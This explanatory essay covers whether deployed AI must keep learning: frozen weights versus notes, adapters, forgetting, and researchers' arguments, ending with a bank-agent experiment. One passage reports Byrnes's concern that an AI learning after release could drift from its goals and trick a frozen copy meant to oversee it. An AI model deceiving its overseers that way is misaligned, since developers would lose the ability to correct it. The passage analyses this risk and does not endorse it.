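# Whether Competitive AI Must Keep Learning After Release, and What Freezing Its Parts Costs

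## What stays fixed and what can change once an AI system is in use

The AI systems that people use for conversation, translation or programming are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights until it responds to inputs roughly as they want. They then usually freeze the weights (hold them fixed), test the network and release it. After that, use does not change the weights. The world keeps changing, though, and researchers disagree over whether a frozen network can keep up with one that continues to learn.

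### A coding assistant and a new library

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, freeze the weights, evaluate the frozen model and release it in January. In March a new software library comes out, a package of ready-made functions that programmers can call. CodeBot's weights contain nothing about it. Users keep using the January model for months while the developers gather feedback and train and evaluate a second version. The developers then release that version, and the cycle repeats.

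According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never alters the weights behind a given model name and releases improved versions under new names. The software around the model, such as the router that distributes requests and the safety classifiers, can still change at any time, and this occasionally shifts the model's visible behaviour a little. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM gives a common reason for keeping weights static, which is that people trust a tool that works today the way it worked yesterday.

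A frozen model's knowledge goes out of date. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues describe every released model as a snapshot of the world at the time of training. That snapshot is older than the release date suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the date 29 September 2025 in its name and had training data up to July of that year, but Anthropic put the limit of its reliable knowledge at January, so it was already about eight months behind when it was released.

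Users do not always allow for a model's knowledge cutoff. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) includes six conversations in which people asked for code using the latest version of a library, as if the model were up to date. In three of them, the model mentioned its cutoff but made suggestions anyway. One user, after some failed debugging, worked out that the code relied on an outdated version and pasted in a link to the official documentation.

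Six conversations only illustrate the problem, but *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured it on three widely used Python libraries. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. Nearness to the training cutoff did not explain the decline. Training mixes many versions of a library into one set of weights, and some of the wrong answers would have been right for a different version. Newer generations of models narrowed the gap, but more recent training is only a partial fix. Giving the models the right documentation added 10 to 20 points. The models had no tools in these tests. An assistant that can look things up should do better if something prompts it to look, but an outdated call that still runs gives it no reason to check.

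Drift is change over time in the data or facts that a system meets in use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from Berkeley, distinguishes drift from the arrival of a new domain, meaning a different kind of task. It also distinguishes two kinds of drift that call for opposite responses. When the data follow a slow trend, as in yearly company accounts, the best policy is to keep whatever holds from one year to the next. When a single fact changes, such as the arguments a library function takes from March onwards, the system has to overwrite that fact and leave related facts unchanged.

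### Where new knowledge can go

CodeBot's developers and users have several places to put what it needs to know about the March library.

| Place | What persists | Who shares it | How to undo it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window: the text the model can take into account at one time | Nothing after the session | One user, one session | Start a new session | The prompt, if many people will reuse it |
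| External memory: notes or documents outside the model | The notes, until deletion or expiry | One user, a team or an organisation | Delete the note | The model together with its notes |
| Adapter: a small set of new weights added to a frozen model | The added weights | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Detach it | The model with the adapter attached, on old tasks and new |
| Some or all of the model's own weights | The changed weights | Every user of that version | Restore a saved copy | The whole model |

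The quickest route is the context window. A user pastes the library's documentation into the conversation, and CodeBot can often use it straight away. This is in-context learning, in which material in the window helps the model do a task better without changing its weights. For *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,670 programming tasks that a small coding model had failed in all three attempts. The model solved 67.2% of them when the prompt included examples of the relevant function, and 71.4% when it included a full bundle of documentation and source code. Those figures assume that somebody supplies exactly the right material. Accuracy fell when a search program had to pick the material from a pool, even on tasks where the search results included the right function.

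External memory stores notes outside the model, and software adds them to the context window when they seem relevant, so users don't have to paste in the same information repeatedly. In Claude Code, a coding assistant, each session begins with an empty window. Two kinds of plain text file carry knowledge between sessions, instructions that people write and notes that the assistant writes from their corrections. Anthropic advises keeping the instruction files under 200 lines because the assistant follows long ones less reliably. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, a file can apply to a whole company, one project team or a single person. GitHub's Copilot assistant has a similar system, which shares facts about a code repository with everyone who uses the memory feature there but keeps personal preferences specific to each user. Copilot checks each fact against the current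 code before relying on it, and the system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

Deleting a repository fact removes it for everyone, but Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* warns that asking the assistant to forget the fact only marks it down. Because these notes are shared, one wrong note about the March library could mislead a whole team until somebody finds it.

An adapter is the first entry in the table where learning involves weights. It adds a small set of weights to the backbone, the large pretrained model on which a system's smaller task-specific parts rest. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and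 A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on an AI news site, likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Developers can remove the adapter, but while it is in place, the combination is in effect a different model from the one they tested.

Changing the model's weights is the most far-reaching option. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, can change all of the weights or only some layers. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the options by the resources they require and their reliability. Storing information in the weights takes the most resources, but the model then recalls it most dependably because it doesn't have to search for it. Notes take few resources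 to write and people can read them, but they are useful only if the system retrieves the right ones. The context window is the fastest option, but its contents are the most easily lost. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning a model on other functions did little by itself to help it with an unseen function, but made it better at using documentation for that function when it was provided.

Changes to a model's weights are hard to undo. Restoring last month's copy removes a mistake along with everything useful the model has learned since. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative holds that nobody can yet reliably remove only the mistake. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar at which Bartlomiej Twardowski described how deleting a single concept from a model can disturb seemingly unrelated ones. Because of this entanglement,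 even a small edit to a few layers calls for tests of the whole model, since the unchanged layers now receive different inputs.

### Two meanings of "continual learning"

Much of the argument in this field comes from using "continual learning" in two senses. It can mean any lasting improvement from experience gained in use, however the system achieves it, or only changing the weights, which is more clearly called "weight updating".

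A short formula from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how AI agents improve over a series of work assignments, covers both. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, and e for new experience. Learning is then an update U that turns the old state into a new one:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

When the weights are frozen, only the stored material changes, giving (θ, s′). If that change improves the system's later work, it still counts as continual learning in the broad sense. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the term this way for an agent that gained lasting ability from corrections without changes to its weights.

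*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that stored notes are an engineering substitute for learning, because the model reading them is the same frozen model every session and the ability disappears if the notes do. This is correct about the mechanism, and it may matter for how well a system handles situations its notes do not cover. It matters less for competition between products, since a customer whose code now runs has no particular reason to care whether the improvement is in the model's weights or in its notes. Frozen models with notes are also the norm in practice, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of repeated weight updates.

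When a system changes is a separate question from where it changes. A system can change after every interaction, which Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* calls online learning. Alternatively, its developers can collect experience, retrain in a batch and release a new fixed version. This second approach is called "continuous training", but it is a series of separate runs, and each produces an identifiable version that somebody can test and then accept or reject.

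Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, produces a new version of its model from live use as often as every five hours. Each candidate goes through a set of tests before release, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site. Users are therefore always working with a frozen model, though it may be replaced within hours. If the model's weights instead changed each time a user accepted or rejected a suggestion, the version that passed the tests would stop existing soon after release, and the test results would no longer apply to the model in use.

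A single system can have both fixed and changing parts. Copilot's notes, for example, change from one interaction to the next while its weights stay the same. Participants in the seminar that Kanan and colleagues report favoured a combination in which a system learns quickly through its context and its developers periodically train the useful part of what it learned into the weights.

### Why new training damages old abilities

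Weight updating has a well-known hazard. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, and researchers have known of it since 1989. It follows from how training works. Suppose that CodeBot already handles older libraries, with error A, and now trains on the March library, with error B. Each training step moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that most reduces B. To a first approximation, the effect on the old error is

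change in A ≈ −η (∇A · ∇B)

where ∇A and ∇B are the gradients, the directions in which each error rises fastest. If the two roughly agree, the old skill improves along with the new one. If they conflict, the product is negative and A goes up. Nothing in the procedure resists this, because A plays no part in choosing the step.

To help a network keep earlier abilities while it learns new ones, developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or freeze part of the network and train the rest. All three methods involve a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (gaining new ones). A completely frozen network has perfect stability and no plasticity. Training for longer does not necessarily restore the balance, because some networks become less able to learn anything new after long training, a problem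 called loss of plasticity.

The size of an update does not reliably indicate how much a model will forget. At the same seminar, Joost van de Weijer reported catastrophic forgetting in image generators after even minimal changes to their weights. Hou and colleagues survey experiments in which language models with 1 to 7 billion weights got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. Their survey also covers a finding that part of the measured loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevents this.

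A standard score for forgetting takes the model's accuracy on each earlier task at the end of all training, subtracts its accuracy just after it learned that task, and averages the differences. If CodeBot solved 80% of the older tasks in January and 74% after training on the March library, it scores −6 points.

### What freezing costs, and how to tell

An AI system can have frozen components, which are trained parts whose weights stay fixed while other parts train or change. For example, a backbone can stay frozen while an adapter on top of it trains. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module updates its own weights beside a frozen core. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of modular memory, cautions that this kind of module can itself suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which case the problem has only moved into the module.

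The competitiveness cost of freezing all or part of a system is what the developer gives up relative to rivals in performance, money or time. It can be zero if notes or an adapter do the job equally well, or negative if, for example, frozen layers protect abilities that full retraining would have damaged.

Comparing a new model with last year's frozen one reveals little about the effect of freezing if the new model is also larger and had more data. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* starts every method from the same model and gives it the same sequence of tasks and the same amount of computing at each stage, whether the method rewrites a prompt or retrains all the weights. A similar test of CodeBot would give the frozen and retrained versions the same material on the March library, then test both on older libraries as well as the new one to detect forgetting. Computing use is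 harder to compare because training uses it once, whereas a note uses a little every time the model reads it. The answer can therefore depend on how many people use the assistant and for how long.

Whether an AI system must keep learning in use to compete is a separate question from how much performance a developer loses by freezing trained parts of it so that they can be tested. Even if the system must keep learning, the loss could be close to zero if most of the learning that matters can happen outside the frozen parts.

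## Arguments over whether deployed AI must keep learning

Most people in this dispute agree that an AI system has to keep learning new things after release to stay useful. They disagree about whether notes and longer context windows are enough or the weights have to change as well.

### A worker who is always new to the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case against current systems in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He uses "continual learning" in the broad sense. He argues that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A language model cannot do this, he says, because users have no way to give it lasting feedback, so it can handle many of the tasks in an office job without getting better at the job. Patel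 thought that if all AI progress had stopped that June, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

Patel's evidence comes from more than a hundred hours of building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten. They improved within a session, and after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs himself, their suggestions for the next one were good. By the end of the session, however, they had lost what they had learned about his style.

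Patel doubts that written notes can make up for a model's inability to keep learning. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions about what went wrong, a method by which nobody would learn to play. He also found that after Claude Code compressed a session into a summary, it would undo an optimisation the two had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

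The saxophone is a hard case for learning from text, since playing it is a physical skill and most office work is already text. Patel grants that summaries suit software engineering better than other fields. The Claude Code failure can also be explained by a bad summary. Patel's argument is strongest for things like editorial taste, where an experienced person may not be able to say what they have learned.

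Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the essay, agreed with much of it but thought that further training could resemble human learning more than Patel allowed. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. An AI system could do the same through reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Models do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and need far more examples, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought that in mid-2025 models were usually limited by something other than their inability to learn on the job, since they still failed at programming tasks that take a person three hours. This objection weakens as models improve at single tasks, because learning from one task to the next then becomes a larger share of what they lack.

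Patel put the argument more sharply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He takes AGI to mean AI that could fully automate about 95% of knowledge work.

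Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this would be easy to train for. Patel agrees, but says nobody would find it worthwhile to build one training process for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task, when a human assistant can learn both without them.

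Developers can take a middle position between the two halves of Patel's dilemma by training common skills once, which is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn Excel separately, and leaving the rest to be learned on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The dispute is then over how much company-specific knowledge jobs require and whether notes can hold it.

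A commenter under the December essay suggested considering the whole group of AI agents instead of a single one. The group could notice that it lacked a skill, build a training environment for it and retrain its own model. It might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The commenter made an exception for winning a war, because no one can fight a thousand wars at once for practice. The biologist's slides look like another exception if only one laboratory prepares them that way.

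In June Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December he expected some company to release a feature called continual learning within a year, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He does not expect the first company to succeed to dominate the market. He thinks rivals would work out how the feature was built, and the millionth AI consultant would notice little that the other 999,999 had missed. So even if Patel is right that lasting learning is valuable, a company slow to offer it may have time to catch up.

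### Solving the problem of new knowledge once

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, uses "continual learning" more narrowly. His main examples are brains and game-playing programs that keep changing their weights and improving for as long as they run. For him, the system has to form new ways of thinking that later learning can build on, as well as keep track of new facts.

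One of Byrnes's arguments is that freezing a model's weights after release complicates development, because developers must solve the same problem twice, by two different mechanisms. The problem is reconciling conflicting ideas, which Byrnes regards as more or less the core problem of AGI. Suppose a system has learned that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a minimum wage should reduce employment, and then comes across many studies in which it did not. The system has to work out a subtler view that fits both. A brain does this the same way whenever the conflict arises. A language model changes its weights if the conflict arises in training, but after release it has only its fixed weights and whatever it can compute from the text in front of it.

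A reader objected that brains also have two mechanisms, short-term and long-term memory. Another said that people on the sedative Rohypnol can't form lasting memories but can remember a name for a couple of minutes. Byrnes was mildly surprised by this but thought the biology was uncertain enough for his view to be compatible with it. Even if he is right about brains, the argument gives developers a reason to want a single mechanism but doesn't show that they need one. Training before release already works very well, so developers may find it easier to improve the second mechanism than to replace both.

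Byrnes also makes a stronger claim, that continual learning "or something with similar effects" is essential for capability and bad for safety. An AI probably has to form new ideas after release to invent much, but those ideas may also change how it sees its goals. He compares the AI to a new president who sincerely wants to resist corruption for the whole term. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and meet regularly with a sensible friend, but has no sure way to control what they will want later. Developers could keep a copy of the AI from its first day and let it veto some of the later version's decisions. But the later version might trick the copy, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the copy would hold it back.

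*What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 research conference keynote, supports the safety part of this claim. It warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model.

The phrase "something with similar effects" makes Byrnes's claim about what AI needs compatible with frozen weights. If a frozen model with notes became able to develop new ideas over months of use, it would meet his requirement for capability and bring the same safety problem. He needs a further argument to show that the weights themselves have to change.

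### A model that has never seen linear algebra

That argument rests on a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, however long it reasoned in writing, while a person with the same books and a notepad would succeed after some weeks or months because her brain would change as she read.

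His reason has to do with how language models compute. Most are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each run through the stack to produce one new token is a forward pass. Let h(t, l) stand for what the model has computed at token t by layer l. Then

h(t, l) = F(h(1, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1))

where F is the calculation that layer l performs. Each layer can use only what the layer below it has computed, at this token and earlier ones. Nothing passes from a high layer back to a lower one. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 steps in a row, where each step needs the result of the one before. A longer textbook gives every layer more to work on in parallel but does not add any layers.

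Linear algebra is hard for a model to learn this way because its ideas build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the model needs 30 layers to work out matrix multiplication from the textbook, it can't start on ideas that depend on matrix multiplication until layer 31. A model that was trained on linear algebra avoids this delay because its weights already contain the basic ideas, so even its lowest layers can use them.

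A commenter replied that written reasoning removes the limit. When a model writes a token, the top layer's result becomes part of the input to the bottom layer on the next pass. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain of computation can in principle be a million steps long. The model could work out what a matrix is and write a clear explanation, which its early layers could then use. Models also keep the intermediate results for earlier text, and the commenter argued that these can do much the same job as updated weights.

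Another participant pointed out that this route has a bottleneck, because all the work of a forward pass has to go through the choice of one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas one layer passes thousands of numbers to the next.

Byrnes answered that the model's written reasoning is just more text. The textbooks already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation, so it can't help much for the model to write this down again. On every pass, the model has to make sense of the books and its own notes from scratch, well enough to choose a useful next token. He does not believe that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The commenter thought that such a text might exist for a model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach the model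 to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several and to notice when one has not worked. This might be messy and slow, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

Neither of them disputes the limit on a single pass, and Byrnes accepts that in a trivial sense a model can compute anything by writing out the steps. They disagree about whether an idea gets easier to use once a frozen model has worked it out. It does for a person, because working it out changes her brain. A frozen model would have to find and write a passage of text from which a few layers could recover the idea. This clearly works for small novelties, since coding models can use unfamiliar library functions when they have the documentation. But a library function mostly combines ideas the model already has, so this is weak evidence that the same method would work for a whole new field.

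As Byrnes says, nobody has run the experiment. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models do worse on unusual private code with many interlocking parts, and that people doing very original work report models falling back on familiar ideas. The spending fits his view, but companies would also spend this way if training were the cheapest way to give models knowledge that everyone needs. He added that mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new conceptual frameworks, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend.

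Byrnes makes a related argument about imitation. If a transformer watches a program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds, from random play to expertise, and developers then freeze the transformer, it may copy the program's play well at any stage it saw. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving as the program would, because it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the program does by changing its own weights millions of times. One reader cited a published experiment in which such an imitator seemed to overtake its teacher, but conceded after a closer look that the graph could not show this. The imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph included. Another reader built a small network that learned by imitation to choose between slot machines over 50 rounds and then kept improving up to round 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest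 version of the claim, but the task is very simple and the network, unlike a transformer, carries results forward from step to step.

### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay from early 2026, makes the case that notes are enough for most practical purposes. After each task the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context window from then on, and longer documentation, which it stores on disk and looks up when needed. The weights change only when the developer releases a new model. The essay gives some made-up numbers to show how much room this leaves. A window of 1 million tokens, with half kept free for the current task, has space for 500,000 tokens of memories. Ten tasks a day that each leave 1,000 tokens use up 10,000 a day, and

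(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then, the author supposes, a better model is out. It inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Days until the memories fill their space |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 1,000 tokens of memories a day instead of 10,000 | 500 |
| A window of 2 million tokens | 150 |
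| Tasks that need 900,000 tokens each | 10 |
| One shared set of memories for a team with 100 tasks a day | 5 |

The author regards 1,000 tokens a task as pessimistic, since most memories could point to a document, and few people memorise 6,000 words of new material every day for life. That is reasonable for one worker but less so for a shared assistant, although lessons would also repeat across a team's tasks.

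The assumption that the next model will arrive in time is weaker. Elsewhere the essay says a new model comes out every few months, and with 90 days between releases, the memories would have to stay below about 5,600 tokens a day. The next model also needs room for new notes. If it can halve the old ones and the window stays the same size, it gains room for 25 days of notes rather than 50.

A growing context window would help. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, 1 million tokens would become about 1.6 million in 50 days, enough to keep every old note and leave room for 50 more days of new ones. But the longest windows have grown more slowly. Transformer reported in early 2026 that several companies offered between 1 and 2 million tokens, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, outdated by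 then, had already reached.

Even when a model has room for notes, it may not use them well. Anthropic advises keeping Claude Code's instruction files to at most 200 lines. At 20 tokens a line, that is 4,000 tokens, which the model in the example would write in its first four tasks. The model would also have to read about 125 million tokens of memories over the 50 days if it loaded them all once for every task. Moving most of the material into documentation eases both problems, but then the model has to know when to look something up and find the right page.

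The author admits that models were not yet good at writing useful notes. To do so, a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would react to the note. One model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up notes that had nothing to do with the conversation. The author proposes to train the skill directly. A model would finish a task and write its notes, a new copy would attempt another task with those notes, and the reward would depend on how well both copies did, minus a penalty for length. Around 89% of the second tasks would be similar to the first and 10% quite different, so that the model would also learn when to ignore its notes. The proposal is plausible, but the author had not tested it.

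The most serious objection concerns skills that people cannot write down. One commenter pointed out that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but cannot learn to play like the best humans that way, and saw no sign that larger models would soon be able to. The author replied that a model could take notes on its mistakes in a new game and the reasons for them, and use those notes to play better each time. Both can be right, since notes may turn a novice into a decent player without producing a master. How much this matters commercially depends on how many jobs require a master's level of skill that is missing from the training data.

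Developers can also put local knowledge into the weights without having the model learn continuously. Another commenter imagined a legal AI company fine-tuning a general model for law, then for one country's law, then for a single firm and its departments. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* (2026), Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, founders of the startup Engram, propose building a team's knowledge into the weights so that the model knows a company as an employee of several years would. They have a commercial interest in the idea. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that when a better general model comes out, a company with its own weights has to train them again, whereas a company that keeps notes can give them to the new model the same day. Private weights also make it harder for the provider to serve many customers from one shared model.

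The two sides are closer than they seem. The author points out that if the 50 days between models shrank to an hour, a system that relied on notes in between would function the same as one that updated its weights. In any case, notes that people publish openly can end up in the next model's training data.

### Learning from experience in a big world

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI systems must be able to keep learning after release by themselves, without engineers who select the data and decide how to train on it. They say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". In their view, a larger training set is not enough, because real data keep changing and always contain cases that the training set did not include. Fine-tuning helps, but it takes a lot of expert work and may fail.

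Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M controls which of them learns, from what and when. Engineers currently make these choices themselves. They first train a language model to predict text, then train it in a separate stage on people's ratings of its answers.

"Essentially nothing" is accurate only for the weights, and the paper mentions that users can adapt models through prompts. The argument that the world keeps changing supports frequent retraining by engineers, such as Cursor's new versions every few hours, about as well as it supports a system that trains itself. It is stronger where each setting is different and nobody will pay engineers to prepare for it, as with a robot in a particular home. Shibhansh Dohare, a researcher in the field, told Transformer that a robot can encounter far more kinds of situation than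 a text-only system.

System M would stay fixed during the system's life, so even this self-directed learner would have a frozen component that somebody could examine. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that auditing and constraining System M may be necessary, because a system that explores more freely is harder to keep to its intended goals. They also think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. If so, it does not yet threaten frozen products.

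Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further and argues that any system has to keep learning, by which he means changing its weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he and his former student Khurram Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, not least because it contains many other minds. Any system therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation for its current part of the world will be a poor one for the next. Sutton also finds it odd to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns.

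The interviewers objected that assistants already remember things about their users. Javed agreed that context can change how a model behaves but said that the weights have to change too. He gave the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. The brain rebuilds a basic skill after something that had been true for 20 years stops being true. This is a good example of learning that notes would handle badly, though few software products face such a drastic change between versions.

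Javed counts Cursor's updates as continual learning but considers them inefficient because they pool data from many users. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. He and Sutton propose training new models from scratch with algorithms that also learn how fast each weight should change. Javed expects these models to perform worse than frozen ones at first and improve later, and he believes the large companies are too tied to their products to accept that. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try this approach, so they have an interest in the outcome.

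Sutton has also argued, with David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that learning from experience is the way past the limits of human data. Dupoux and colleagues cite them for the claim that a system that never interacts with an environment cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. This argument is about where training data should come from, and it doesn't show that a system must keep learning after release. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, without human games, and its developers could then have frozen it without losing any skill.

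### The view that scaling will take care of it

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the question distracts from what is driving progress. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive to researchers that they lose sight of whether it matters. He expects that if companies keep scaling up their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning, without a separate breakthrough. He thinks someone will eventually solve continual learning in the stricter sense, but expects that to produce a new type of AI.

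In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, also found Patel's reasons for doubt less persuasive. According to Transformer, he thinks language models would be transformational even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. Even if he is right, a rival that did learn continually might still be more useful than a frozen model.

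Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He has also suggested that longer context windows might solve much of the problem. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. With that year almost over, Anthropic still keeps the weights behind each model name fixed, so any solution in its products has to work through notes, context or new versions. Amodei and Douglas deserve to be taken seriously because they can see results that outsiders cannot, but they also work for a company that sells frozen models.

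Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a much higher standard. In his view, a system with human-level learning would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced and absorb the result without losing what it knew. A model that relies on excellent notes does not meet that standard. Lambert would presumably answer that customers won't care. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen agrees with the critics that people are still better at continual learning than AI, but thinks researchers spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems.

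### What each argument predicts

If notes are enough, an agent that keeps them should be clearly better at its job after six months than in its first week, and each new model should make better use of the same notes. A copy whose weights were also updated on the same experience should have only a small advantage, which should shrink with each generation. If Patel is right, the agent will level off early, especially in work such as video editing, where people struggle to explain what they want. Employers would then keep hiring people even for jobs that a new model starts out doing better than a new employee.

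Byrnes's prediction is the easiest to test, at least on a small scale. Researchers could remove one branch of mathematics from a model's training data, then give the model textbooks on it and vary how long it may reason. Byrnes expects extra reasoning to make little difference, while the commenter who disagreed with him expects it to help a great deal once a model has trained for it. If serial depth is the obstacle, a model with more layers should also do somewhat better. Comparing the model with a second copy fine-tuned on the same textbooks would be useful but not decisive, because Byrnes also doubts that current methods of updating language models count as real learning.

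If Sutton, Javed, and Dupoux and colleagues are right, a frozen system should fall further behind the longer it is used and the more its surroundings differ from its training, even if it has good notes. This should happen in robots before chatbots. Lambert's view implies that users will see steady improvement from one frozen version to the next and will rarely be able to tell that the weights did not change between releases.

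## Experiments in which the weights stay fixed and the notes change

Researchers have tested continual learning in the broad sense on agents that keep notes while their weights stay frozen. In experiments so far, it has worked well when the same kinds of task recurred and much less well when they did not.

### A bank agent that writes its own rules

*Learning on the Job* tested a customer service agent for a simulated bank. The agent goes through the same loop on every task. Suppose a customer who travels a lot wants the card with the most cash back and no annual fee.

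1. The agent talks to the customer, whom another language model plays. It searches the bank's policy documents and uses tools that change the bank's database. In this case it applies for the wrong card.
2. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state and tells the agent that the outcome was wrong. In one version of the experiment, the agent also receives the actions that would have been right.
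3. The agent looks back over the conversation and writes a rule of the form "when a customer wants this, then do that".
4. A memory service stores the rule together with a question that a future agent might ask, so that later searches can find it.
5. The next time a customer makes a similar request, the agent searches its memory, and the rule enters its context window before it acts.

The researchers restricted what the agent could write. If it was told only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead, since it did not know the right answer. If it received a correction, it had to copy product names and amounts exactly, and the software rejected any rule that left one out. Nothing the agent tried to save during a conversation went into the store, because the agent might have been confident but wrong.

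A formula from *Memento-Skills*, which uses a similar loop, makes clear what this kind of learning can change:

P(a | x, M) = Σ μ(c | x, M) · p(a | x, c)

Here x is the situation, M is the collection of notes, μ is the chance that the search picks note c, and p is the chance that the frozen model takes action a after reading that note. The sum runs over all the notes. Learning changes M and sometimes μ, but never p. Suppose the search finds the right note 60% of the time, and the model succeeds 80% of the time with that note and 20% of the time with any other. The agent then succeeds 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A perfect search would raise this to 80%, and any further gain would need a better note or a better model.

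### What the rules were worth

The agent attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times. Both the baseline agent and the agents with notes could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents, but the baseline had no memory of earlier attempts. Any improvement over the baseline was therefore in addition to what document search provided. The researchers used Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

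| Model | Notes it could read | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from right-or-wrong verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's, from corrections | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
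| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's, from corrections | 31.4% | 46 |

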